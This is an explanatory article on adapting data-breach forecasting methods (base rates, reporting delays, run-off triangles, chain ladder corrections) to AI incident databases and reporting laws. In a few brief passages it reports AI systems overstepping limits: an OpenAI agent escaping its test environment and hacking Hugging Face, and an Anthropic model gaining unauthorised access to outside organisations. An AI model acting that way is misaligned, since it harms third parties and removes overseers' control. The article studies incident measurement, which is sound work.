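# Forecasting AI incidents with the methods of data-breach research

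## Breach records, AI incident records and what a forecast from them claims

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm. For example, a robotaxi hits a cyclist, a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her father, or a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. Some definitions also include near harm. Forecasting AI incidents means using past incidents to estimate how many to expect in a coming period, how severe they will be and whom they will affect. The practice is young, but the study of data breaches offers a precedent. Like AI incidents, breaches are failures of digital systems that occur in every kind of organisation, and organisations are often reluctant to discuss them. Researchers have still counted and modelled breaches for nearly two decades.

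### How breaches came to leave a public record

A data breach is illegal and unauthorised access to personal information that puts its security, confidentiality or integrity at risk. This is roughly the US National Association of Attorneys General's definition, which Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) adopt in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, an actuarial study of eight US states. In practice, breach records also include lost laptops, stolen paper files and data that somebody put online by mistake.

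An organisation that loses its customers' data has good reason to keep quiet, because disclosure damages its name, but notification laws now require it to disclose. California passed its law in 2002, and the last two US states, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018. Typically a state first required organisations to tell the people affected, and later required them to tell the state's attorney general as well. California added that second duty in January 2012, for breaches affecting more than 500 Californians. Avanzi and colleagues found that by June 2023 seventeen attorneys general were publishing the breaches they collected. In Australia, notifications in the first year of the mandatory scheme were 712 per cent higher than in the last voluntary year. Much of the increase presumably came from organisations disclosing more of their breaches, rather than suffering more of them.

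The best-known compilation of the American filings is the Data Breach Chronology. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a small consumer-advocacy nonprofit, began it in 2005 after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, according to its *Data Breach Chronology FAQ*. On 25 November 2026, the nonprofit's *Data Breaches* page listed 106,453 notifications, 40,116 unique breach events and 5.93 billion people affected. The last figure counts a person once for each breach that affected them.

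The gap between the first two numbers matters to a forecaster. Each row in the Chronology is one notification to one government agency, so a break-in at a single payroll company can produce dozens of rows as its clients file in several states. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *The Data Breach Chronology Now Tracks Vendors* (2026) describes an April update that identifies the vendor at fault and links the related filings. Each row now has 65 fields, including the type of organisation, the method of the breach, the kinds of information exposed, the dates and the number of people affected. The filings come from 20 state attorneys general and the federal health department.

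Privacy Rights Clearinghouse warns users that the Chronology is not a complete record of American breaches and that its matching of duplicates is imperfect. Staff curated the list by hand until 2019, when the organization began using software, including AI tools, to extract the facts from government postings and notification letters. Much of the academic work uses the older list, which covers 2005 to 2018. A trend line that combines the older and newer records partly reflects this change of method.

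### The AI records

No collection of AI incidents is as large. The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened in 2020. Its editors review submissions, many of them press reports, and number each incident they accept. Its stated scope is "harms or near harms" from AI systems in the real world. In mid-November 2026 the highest incident number on its home page was 1828, which only approximates the count because the numbers are identifiers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, after years with fewer than 100 each.

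The other large source is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its software scans news from around the world, groups articles about the same event, and labels each event an incident if harm occurred or a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, ten times the other database's total. The hazard category is broad. One entry for 10 November 2026 concerns fraudsters in Turkey who used AI to imitate the owners of hacked WhatsApp accounts and took money from their contacts. Another entry for that date, which counts equally toward the total, is a prediction by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI may cost the country 800,000 jobs over fifteen years. The numbers are high even without hazards. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents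 in January 2026.

The OECD accurately describes its tool as a monitor of media discourse. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage.

Breach records exist because a law required somebody to file them, while AI incident records exist because a journalist or somebody else published an account that an editor or a program then picked up. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that as of May 2026 only the European Union and California had laws requiring AI-specific reports, with New York to follow in 2027. These laws cover a narrow set of serious events and developers, and none requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive. Australia may also introduce a reporting requirement. According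 to an entry in the OECD monitor, its prime minister announced plans in November 2026 for a regulator that would require rapid incident reporting, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website.

Editors' choices affect which incidents such a record contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviews the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, many of which concern Kosovo. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, writes that reports of manipulated media around the country's election led him to read the local press and then to work backwards through older stories that had received little or no attention abroad. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurred in a place or a period. The incidents are real, but their number depends on what Atherton read, so extrapolating it would not forecast how often such incidents will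 occur in Kosovo.

### Three forecasts, and the quantities behind them

Records like these can support three different forecasts. The first is how many incidents the database will record, such as the number dated 2027 that it will hold by the end of 2028. The second is how large incidents will be, such as the probability that some breach next year will expose more than 100 million people. The third is which organisation or system, such as a particular hospital or chatbot, will have the next incident. A model can do well at one of these and be useless at the others. For example, a good estimate of the yearly total does not identify the victims. Predicting the victims also requires data on organisations that had no incident, which a list of incidents does not include.

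Suppose a city licenses delivery robots to use its pavements, and in 2025 they drive 1 million kilometres and have 20 collisions that cause damage. *Frequency* is the number of events in a period, here 20 a year. *Severity* is the size of each event, here its cost. Eighteen of the collisions cost $1,000 each, one costs $12,000, and one, in which a pedestrian breaks a hip, costs $170,000. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an event could happen, here kilometres driven. The *base rate* is the number of past events per unit of exposure or time, here 20 per million kilometres.

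For 2026 the operators plan 3 million kilometres. The forecast is then two multiplications:

expected events = base rate × exposure = 20 × 3 = 60

expected loss = expected events × mean severity = 60 × $10,000 = $600,000

The second figure hangs on one accident. Without the broken hip, mean severity drops to about $1,600 and the expected loss to about $95,000.

The first is shaky for another reason, which is that somebody has to choose the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Suppose ten other cities together recorded 50 collisions in 10 million kilometres. Their rate is 5 per million, which would mean 15 collisions in 2026 instead of 60. This city's own record is the better guide if it has narrower pavements, for example, and the larger set is better if the city just had a bad year, but the arithmetic can't show which is the case.

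Some collisions may also never reach the record. If the operators report only half of them, the true rate is 40 per million kilometres, and 120 collisions will happen in 2026, of which 60 will be recorded. The original forecast would then match the number of recorded collisions but be only half the number that happened.

Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about AI incident counts, which in their account mix at least three things. Written as a formula:

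recorded events = reporting propensity × exposure × incidents per unit of exposure

*Reporting propensity* is the share of actual events that end up in the record. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. That rise could come from more diligent collection, wider use of AI or more harmful systems, and the count alone does not distinguish between them. The OECD notes on its monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure adjusts for the amount of news coverage, but not for how much AI is used.

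### How old breach forecasting is

*A Systematic Review and Taxonomy for Privacy Breach Classification* (Fuchs and Hastings, 2025) categorized the literature from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that breach prediction and risk analysis "have only recently emerged". In its corpus, prediction first appears in 2021 and risk in 2023. By this account, breach research has hardly any forecasting methods that AI incident research could borrow.

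The corpus is 29 papers, and the way the researchers collected them explains the result. They were studying classification, so they used search terms such as "breach classification", "privacy taxonomy" and "breaches categorization", and included only papers that involved classifying or categorising something. Each query returned between 400,000 and more than a million hits, which they screened from the top until the results looked unrelated. They would have been unlikely to find an actuarial paper that fits a probability distribution to breach sizes this way.

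The three papers behind the two dates are also not the kind of forecast discussed here, because by the review's own descriptions none of them works from historical breach reports. The 2021 prediction paper uses network attributes such as protocol and service to predict security threats, the 2024 one predicts privacy leaks from what users post, and the 2023 risk paper examines Android apps that pass information to third parties. Fuchs and Hastings put a 2017 paper on estimating risk for data-breach insurance in their detection category, and a 2023 paper on predicting the outcomes of cyber breaches in classification. So even within the corpus, the dates depend on how each paper was categorized. The claim holds for work on classifying breaches but should not be extended to breach forecasting in general.

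Statistical modelling of breach records is much older. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, already stated the aim to "predict and insure" such risks; the paper appeared in a physics journal in 2010. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes their data as 956 losses of personal identities in the United States between 2000 and 2008. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette published *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* in 2015. Further analyses came from Edwards and colleagues (2016), Romanosky (2016), Eling and Loperfido (2017), Xu and colleagues (2018, on predicting hacking breaches), Jung (2021) and Eling and colleagues (2023). Avanzi and colleagues cite all of these, and wrote their own study partly because the earlier ones disagree about the trend in frequency. A forecaster of AI incidents can therefore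 draw on well over a decade of methods and a record of where they went wrong.

Hardly anyone has applied the methods of data-breach research to AI incidents so far. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a survey presented in July, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe that incident forecasting is established practice in other safety-critical fields, citing examples from epidemiology, aviation, shipping and cybersecurity. They find that work on AI incidents has mostly looked for causes and general patterns. They list as an open problem the question of which forecasting methods from those other fields can be adapted to the specific characteristics of AI systems.

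### What the methods take for granted

Breach models need five things from a record, and AI incident records supply them unevenly.

The definition of an event has to stay the same throughout a forecast. The Chronology gives 106,453 events if one counts filings and 40,116 if one counts breaches, and a forecaster can use either count as long as they use it consistently. The definition is still unsettled for AI incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

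A forecaster needs to know how the share of events that get reported changes over time, but the record doesn't have to be complete. Avanzi and colleagues point out that if the same share is reported every year, the reported counts will still follow the true trend. A steady share is plausible under a fixed legal duty to report, but much less plausible for a record that grows when an editor takes an interest in a new country.

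Forecasters also need to know exposure, at least roughly. Breach researchers can count the businesses in a state, but Mengesha and colleagues write that for most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public.

A forecast also needs enough events. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the typical random variation in a count is about its square root. For the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch, that is about 12, or 8 per cent. But few people want a forecast of AI incidents in general. Atherton divides the batch into ten themes, and the smallest, economic and employment harms, has five entries. The same rule gives a variation of about 2.2 for that theme, or 45 per cent, not counting any uncertainty about reporting.

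The last requirement is that the model allow for dependent events, whereas that rule assumed independence. When one vendor's failure produces forty breach notifications, they provide much less information about next year than forty independent breaches would. AI incident records also contain related events. At least fifteen of the 148 incidents in the batch concern Kosovo, most of them fabricated videos or images of its politicians, and many of those date from the months around its elections.

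## Deciding what counts as one incident

To count incidents, a forecaster needs a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Breach researchers took theirs from breach-notification laws, but the United States has more than fifty such laws with differing rules.

### One breach in several registers, or in none

State laws differ on what data count as personal, so the theft of the same file can be a notifiable breach in one state but not another. They also differ on how many residents a breach must affect before the organisation has to tell the attorney general. Avanzi and colleagues list the rules for 54 states and territories in 2021. Fourteen required notice of every breach, four set the threshold at 250 residents, eight at 500 and seven at 1,000. Four had some other rule, and seventeen did not require notice to the attorney general.

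Suppose a retailer loses the records of 1,100 customers: 450 in California, 400 in Washington, 240 in Oregon and 10 in Indiana. The reporting threshold is about 500 residents in California and Washington and 250 in Oregon, so the retailer doesn't have to file in those states. Indiana requires notice of every breach, so this one enters the public record only there, as a breach affecting ten Indiana residents. If the retailer had lost twice as many records in each state, it would have to file in all four, and the number of filings would quadruple.

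The real registers show the effect of these thresholds. Avanzi and colleagues found that 7 per cent of the breaches on Indiana's list affected more than 500 state residents, compared with 90 per cent on Washington's. They therefore divided the eight states' records into 15 segments by state and size, and compared states only on breaches that met the same definition.

A breach at a shared supplier can be counted as one incident or several. In 2017 the travel technology company Sabre suffered a breach in a reservation system that many other businesses used. The older version of the Data Breach Chronology lists this as one event, under Sabre. The attorneys general list it as several, one for each client that filed. Avanzi and colleagues prefer the separate entries because they write for insurers, who may have to pay a claim for each client. Someone forecasting how often suppliers get hacked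 would want to count the breach once.

### Five definitions of an AI incident

AI incident records have the same problems, and the definitions are further apart. The table compares two databases and three laws.

| Definition | Do near misses count? | Harm required | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | None (voluntary) |
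| OECD | No; the monitor lists hazards separately | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of rights | None (collected from news) |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
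| California, SB 53 | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |

The AI Incident Database is the broadest in counting near misses as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) gives the example of the database's Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. Under the OECD's definition, running a red light is not an incident if no one is hurt and nothing is damaged.

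Adding the OECD's hazards to its incidents would not give the same scope, because a hazard is a looser idea than a near miss. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define hazards as conditions that could lead to an incident, and near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's hazards include forecasts of job losses, which fit neither definition.

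The American laws are at the other extreme. California treats a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a cyber breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would meet neither threshold. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the bar at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final text adopts California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed the act in December 2025.

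The European definition has gaps that are not obvious from its wording. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the law's text, the maker of an AI system that is itself a medical device reports only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. A count of Article 73 reports would therefore omit a patient's death caused by such a device.

### Which duties are in force

In December 2026 only some of these duties have any practical effect. California's has applied since January, and New York's begins in 2027.

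Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. This duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July, and the rules on high-risk systems, including these, now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

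Another European duty already applies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", under an article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review notes that the July amendment did not change the timetable for the duties on these models.

Lawyers already disagree about what this duty covers. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI filed a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the Act may not have required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If companies file when in doubt, the number of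 filings will depend partly on how cautious their lawyers are.

None of these duties has yet given forecasters a public series, since none requires the authorities to publish individual reports. European reports also go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these authorities has a mandate to combine them. SB 53 does direct California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. That may become the first official count, though the thresholds are so high that the count could well be zero or one.

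### One faulty model in a thousand deployments

Suppose a developer ships a model with a fault, a thousand companies deploy it, and it harms somebody at each of them. This is one incident if the unit is the fault and a thousand if the unit is the company. It could be many thousands if the unit is the person harmed. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit among the field's open problems. More data won't settle it, because each count answers a different question. A regulator asking how often developers ship dangerous faults needs to count faults. An insurer covering the thousand companies needs to count each company, for the same reason that Avanzi and colleagues counted Sabre's clients separately.

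Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, describes two incidents that prompted the AI Office's requests for information. One is the Hugging Face hack. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Counting by developer gives two incidents, while counting by victim gives four.

European law is inconsistent about what counts as one incident. Gomez and colleagues observe that the AI Act and SB 53 both assess incidents one at a time, whereas the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms, requires them to combine related incidents that share a root cause. The difference matters most when each harm is small. At the peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might fall below a threshold if assessed alone, even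 though the whole episode clearly exceeds it.

Article 73 can also produce several documents for one event. Providers report to the authorities of every member state where the incident occurred, and they may send an incomplete first report and a full one later. Anyone who eventually obtains these filings will have to match the ones that describe the same incident, as breach researchers do with state notifications.

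AI incident databases differ in how they group reports into incidents. The OECD monitor's software groups news articles about an event within a four-day window. If a man dies in March after long conversations with a chatbot, his family sues in August and the company settles in January, the coverage can become three entries in two calendar years. The AI Incident Database tends to merge too much, because its editors attach later reports to an existing incident. It held more than 3,000 reports on some 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote about it. One entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when that incident began or ended, and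 they describe a tension between treating it as one incident and treating the harm to each family as a separate one.

The database's editors have proposed cataloguing repeated failures as "variants", meaning incidents that involve the same AI system and the same causes as one already listed, and similar harms. This would keep the repeats visible without adding to the number of incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much these choices can change a trend. They searched both databases for U.S. cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories (articles about the problem in general), one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 concerned individual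 people, and the rest were safety tests and composite stories. So the raw entries rose almost tenfold in one database and sixfold in the other, while individual cases tripled in both. With numbers this small the agreement may be luck, but the tenfold rise clearly does not measure the increase in the number of people harmed.

For the same search, Mengesha and colleagues also counted people instead of entries, using a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described. Their total for the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two composite entries accounted for almost all of the increase.

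Some harms have no distinct events to count. Gomez and colleagues use the term *standing conditions* for continuing, low-level harms that are spread over a large population and have no clear start or finish. Their example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The estimate does not establish that ChatGPT caused those signs, and dividing it into incidents would be arbitrary. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and acting when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A forecaster can likewise predict next year's percentage.

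### How consistently people and models classify incidents

People apply even a precise definition differently. Paeth and colleagues describe this problem in one of the database's classification schemes, a taxonomy of harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its developers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedures. This reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms were particularly hard to annotate because it is often unclear whether they occurred at all.

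Language models are cheap enough to classify every incident. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used a version of Claude Sonnet to sort every incident in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and rate the severity of its harms. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own tool with a panel of people on two questions and found that it differed from them no more than they differed from each other, though they note that such a small test has almost no statistical weight.

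An error rate of 20 per cent can distort the count of serious incidents by more than 20 per cent, because minor incidents greatly outnumber serious ones. A classifier might sort 1,000 incidents, of which 50 are serious. If it misses 10 of the serious ones and labels 30 of the 950 minor ones (about 3 per cent) as serious, it reports 70 serious incidents. That is 40 per cent too many, and nearly half of the 70 are actually minor. If the forecaster switches to a better model the following year, the count may fall even if the number of serious incidents hasn't changed.

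All three checks concern the labels on existing entries. They don't measure whether two editors would create the same number of entries from the same newspaper articles, which matters more for a count.

### One event under each definition

Suppose that early in 2028 a company launches an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Forty ambulance services in Germany and Austria adopt it. In March an update makes the system rank some strokes too low, which affects 200 calls over ten days. Dispatchers notice 194 of the errors in time. In the other six cases the ambulance comes late. One patient dies in Germany, and five others, some of them in Austria, are permanently disabled. Newspapers report the story in March and again in June, when prosecutors open a case.

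| What is counted | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | One update caused everything |
| Organisations exposed | 40 | Every service installed the update |
| People harmed | 6 | One death and five disabilities |
| Harms and near misses | 200 | Includes the errors that dispatchers caught |
| AI Incident Database entries | Probably 1 | Editors would attach the June reports to the March incident |
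| Incidents on the OECD's definition | 1 | The definition allows "a series of events" |
| OECD monitor entries | 2 or more | The June coverage falls outside the window |
| Article 73 reports | At least 2 | One malfunction, with serious harm in two member states |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act reports | 0 | Far below the thresholds, and no loss of control |

The counts range from 0 to 200, and none is a mistake. The Article 73 count also depends on the date. The same event would have required no report under that article in December 2026, because the rules classifying such systems as high-risk did not yet apply. The number of Article 73 reports could therefore rise at the end of 2027 even if ambulance dispatch became no more dangerous.

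### Fixing the definition before looking at the data

A forecaster who chooses the definition of an incident after seeing the yearly totals can get almost any trend. Writing the definition down first guards against this. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe): "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the ambulance example, the question could be "Among European ambulance services that use AI to rank emergency calls, how many faults lead to at least one death or permanent disability per calendar year?"

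The template forces the analyst to name the people or systems at risk, which will later help with measuring exposure. It does not settle every borderline case, so the written definition should also answer these questions:

1. Is the unit a fault, an affected organisation or a person harmed?
2. When do two reports describe the same event? One workable answer is the same system and the same cause, with first harms less than twelve months apart.
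3. Do near misses, safety tests, unproven allegations and general articles count?
4. Which date places an event in a year: the first harm, its discovery or its publication?

When in doubt, it is best to keep one row per affected organisation and give all the rows from one fault a shared identifier, so that the analyst can count either organisations or faults. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse did roughly this when it linked filings to the vendor at fault. Splitting one row per fault into one row per organisation is much harder, because a single row marked "Sabre" does not show how many clients were affected.

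The definition will still need testing. Mengesha and colleagues suggest loosening a question if it yields many partial matches and few full ones, which is sensible but lets the data influence the definition. A compromise is to have two people separately apply the draft to data from one past year, compare their counts, fix the wording, and then freeze it before anyone looks at the other years.

Forecasters who use a series compiled by someone else can't do this, but they can look for signs that it mixes definitions. The most obvious is a jump on the date of a legal or editorial change. California began requiring reports to its attorney general in January 2012 and Washington in July 2015, so a national breach series that draws on both may rise at each date for that reason alone. Another sign is a sudden increase in the share of small breaches, which may mean the compiler has added a state that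 lists many of them, like Indiana.

It also helps to compare the number of entries with the number of distinct events in a sample from each year. The OECD self-harm results had 8 entries per event for 2024 and about 26 for 2025, so the entries exaggerated both the number of events and its growth. Finally, two databases meant to cover the same harm should show roughly the same trend. If entries rise tenfold in one and sixfold in the other, the forecaster should read them before fitting a model to either database.

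## Correcting counts for late reports, missing reports and growing use

A fixed definition keeps the unit of a count the same from year to year, but the count is still the product of exposure, the true rate of incidents and reporting propensity, so changes in the three also multiply. Each row below shows a combination of changes that would produce the 55 per cent growth in the AI Incident Database's annual count between 2024 and 2025.

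| Change in exposure | Change in true rate | Change in reporting propensity | Change in recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.55 | none | none | × 1.55 |
| none | × 1.55 | none | × 1.55 |
| none | none | × 1.55 | × 1.55 |
| × 3 | × 0.43 | × 1.2 | × 1.55 |

In the last row, the count rises by 55 per cent even though AI causes less than half as much harm per use as it did a year earlier. A forecaster needs outside evidence on both exposure and reporting propensity to tell which row applies.

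The cause of a rise also matters to someone who only wants to forecast next year's count. Growth in use may continue for years, whereas the count jumps only once when a database starts covering another language.

### Late reports

The most recent months of any record are incomplete because some of their events haven't been reported yet. Insurers have this problem whenever they close their books, since they owe money for accidents that nobody has claimed for yet. Actuaries call such events *incurred but not reported* (IBNR). They estimate their number from past reporting delays, which they lay out in a *run-off triangle*. Each row is the period in which events happened, and each column is the time since then. Here is an invented incident database at the end of September, in which every incident is reported by the end of the second quarter after the quarter in which it happened.

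| Incidents that happened in | In the record by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 30 | 75 | 100 |
| April–June | 36 | 90 | |
| July–September | 33 | | |

The latest figures in the three rows fall from 100 to 90 to 33, but the second and third rows are still incomplete. The simplest correction, the *chain ladder*, fills the empty cells by assuming that each row will grow as the earlier rows did. Over the first interval, the two rows with data together grew from 66 to 165, a factor of 2.5. Over the second, the only row with data grew from 75 to 100, a factor of 1.33.

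April–June: 90 × 1.33 = 120

July–September: 33 × 2.5 × 1.33 = 110

So incidents have been fairly steady, and 107 of them have not arrived yet.

Avanzi and colleagues write the same idea as a statistical model. The expected number of new reports in row i and column j is

E[C_ij] = α_i × β_j

where α_i reflects how many events happened in period i, and β_j reflects the share that arrive after delay j. The variance is φ times that mean, and φ is above 1 if the counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than independent events at a steady rate would. If φ is the same in every cell, the model gives the same estimates as the chain ladder.

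A triangle needs two dates for each event: when it happened and when it entered the record. The older Data Breach Chronology lacks the date when each breach happened. A forecaster can save a dated copy of an AI incident database every month and see which incidents are new. If the copies show that recent months keep gaining more incidents than the triangle predicted, reports are arriving more slowly than before and the correction is failing.

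### Borrowing somebody else's delays

A forecaster without a triangle may have to use published figures on reporting delays. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, measured the time from breach to submission for 214 breaches at American businesses, all of which entered a public database in the second half of 2012. A quarter were submitted within 18 days, half within 49, three quarters within 155 and 90 per cent within 570. The average was 190 days, almost four times the median, because a few breaches were submitted very late.

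Suppose a flaw in some popular software leads to a wave of breaches on a single day, and 49 days later the database lists 40 of them. Half should have arrived by then, so

expected final count = events recorded so far ÷ share expected by now = 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80

The database should list about 60 breaches after 155 days and about 72 after 570 days. If the breaches happened over several months, the forecaster has to divide each month's count by the share of breaches expected to be listed after that much time.

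The estimate assumes that new breaches arrive as quickly as those in the sample did, which is doubtful even for this database. Breaches submitted before 2010 took about 550 days on average to arrive, possibly because the maintainers were still adding old cases.

The sample also groups breaches by submission date, so it leaves out a breach from late 2012 that somebody submitted in 2014. When breaches are becoming more common, such a sample contains too many recent ones, whose delays are necessarily short, so the correction is too small. A triangle avoids this bias because it groups events by the date they happened.

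The estimate also varies by chance. If each of 80 breaches has an even chance of being in the database by day 49, the number listed will typically vary by four or five. The estimate is twice the number listed, so it will vary by about nine.

Wheatley and colleagues recorded large breaches at about 80 per cent of the historical average in the last two years of their series, but judged the dip to be probably spurious because of reporting delays. In May 2019, they expected the count for the second half of 2018 to grow by another 20 per cent.

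### Why breach studies disagreed about the trend

Earlier studies disagreed about whether American data breaches were becoming more frequent. Avanzi and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes at least partly from the data. Most of the studies used the Data Breach Chronology or one of two commercial databases, from Advisen and SAS. All three combine several kinds of source, and their exact collection standards are unknown.

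A data-breach database can grow for three reasons even if the risk stays the same. States introduced reporting duties at different times, and California's filings alone make up almost 10 per cent of the older Chronology. The press also became more interested in cybersecurity, and the compilers kept adding sources. The last two reasons apply equally to AI incident databases.

To avoid these problems, Avanzi and colleagues used the mandatory filings in eight states that publish both the date of a breach and the date of the report: California, Delaware, Indiana, Maine, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington. They excluded breaches that occurred before each state's reporting duty began. North Dakota's duty dates from 2015, but its list starts in 2019, so they used only the later years. They also merged follow-up notices with the original filings. Then they built quarterly triangles by state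 and size of breach, covering 2012 to 2021.

At least 80 per cent of breaches were reported to the attorney general within a year, and large ones took longer to report than small ones. In most states the delays grew. For breaches affecting more than 500 Californians, the average delay rose from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 in late 2021. For small breaches in Indiana, it rose from 2.2 quarters before late 2017 to 2.9 in mid-2021. Montana's average delay fell slightly, but the share of its filings that arrived in the same quarter as the breach fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Across the states, that share fell from over 30 per cent in 2017 to under 15 per cent in 2021.

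The chain ladder gives the wrong total after a change like this. In the invented triangle, 30 per cent of reports arrive in the first quarter, so 33 early reports imply 110 incidents. If the share has dropped to 15 per cent without anyone noticing, the same 33 reports imply 220 incidents, but the chain ladder still estimates 110. Avanzi and colleagues advise against the basic method for this reason, and their own model lets the pattern of delays change over time.

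Reporting delays in some quarters didn't fit any pattern. Breaches from the third quarter of 2016 were reported unusually late in every state, with a surge of reports about a year after the event. In such cases, as much as 25 per cent of a quarter's total can arrive in a single later quarter, so a low early count is weak evidence that few breaches occurred.

With the late reports added back, the frequency of breaches was fairly stable before 2020, jumped in the first quarter of that year, and stayed higher. It kept rising for large breaches in California and small ones in Indiana, and levelled off in most other cases. The uncorrected counts would have shown a decline after 2020. Even before 2020, the frequency varied from quarter to quarter. The quarterly growth rate for large Californian breaches had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between 2016 and mid-2020.

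The evidence for longer delays is strong, but the estimates for the last few quarters are less certain because they depend heavily on the correction. If 12 per cent of filings arrive in the first quarter, as in Montana at the end of 2021, each filing received represents about eight breaches. The late filings should have arrived by now, so anyone can check the estimates for 2021 against the states' current lists.

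Avanzi and colleagues can't say why the delays grew, because most states don't publish the date when the organisation discovered the breach. Either slower discovery or slower notification could be the cause.

### Reports that never arrive

A triangle estimates only the events that will eventually reach the record. If a fifth of incidents never do, a corrected count of 80 means that 100 happened. Avanzi and colleagues assume that the missing share stayed constant within each state, but they don't measure it, and they note that stiffer penalties could change it.

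Wheatley and colleagues suggest using a representative survey to measure reporting propensity, the share of breaches that get reported. They cite an estimate that 28 per cent of firms had a breach of fewer than 100,000 records in 2018. At that rate, the roughly 109,000 American firms with more than 100 employees would have about 30,000 breaches a year. The Data Breach Chronology at that time held 8,754 breaches from about fourteen years, or some 600 a year. Dividing 600 by 30,000 gives a reporting propensity of about 2 per cent.

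The two numbers don't cover quite the same events. The survey figure probably includes breaches that no law required the firm to disclose, while the Chronology also covers schools and hospitals. But if the true reporting rate is close to 2 per cent, a rise to 3 per cent would increase the count by half even if the number of breaches stayed the same.

Another method estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists, as ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 are in both. The second database contains 40 per cent of the incidents in the first, so if it also contains 40 per cent of all incidents, the total is 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200. This works only if the lists are independent. The two large AI databases both depend on the news, so an incident prominent enough to be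 in one is likely to be in the other. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

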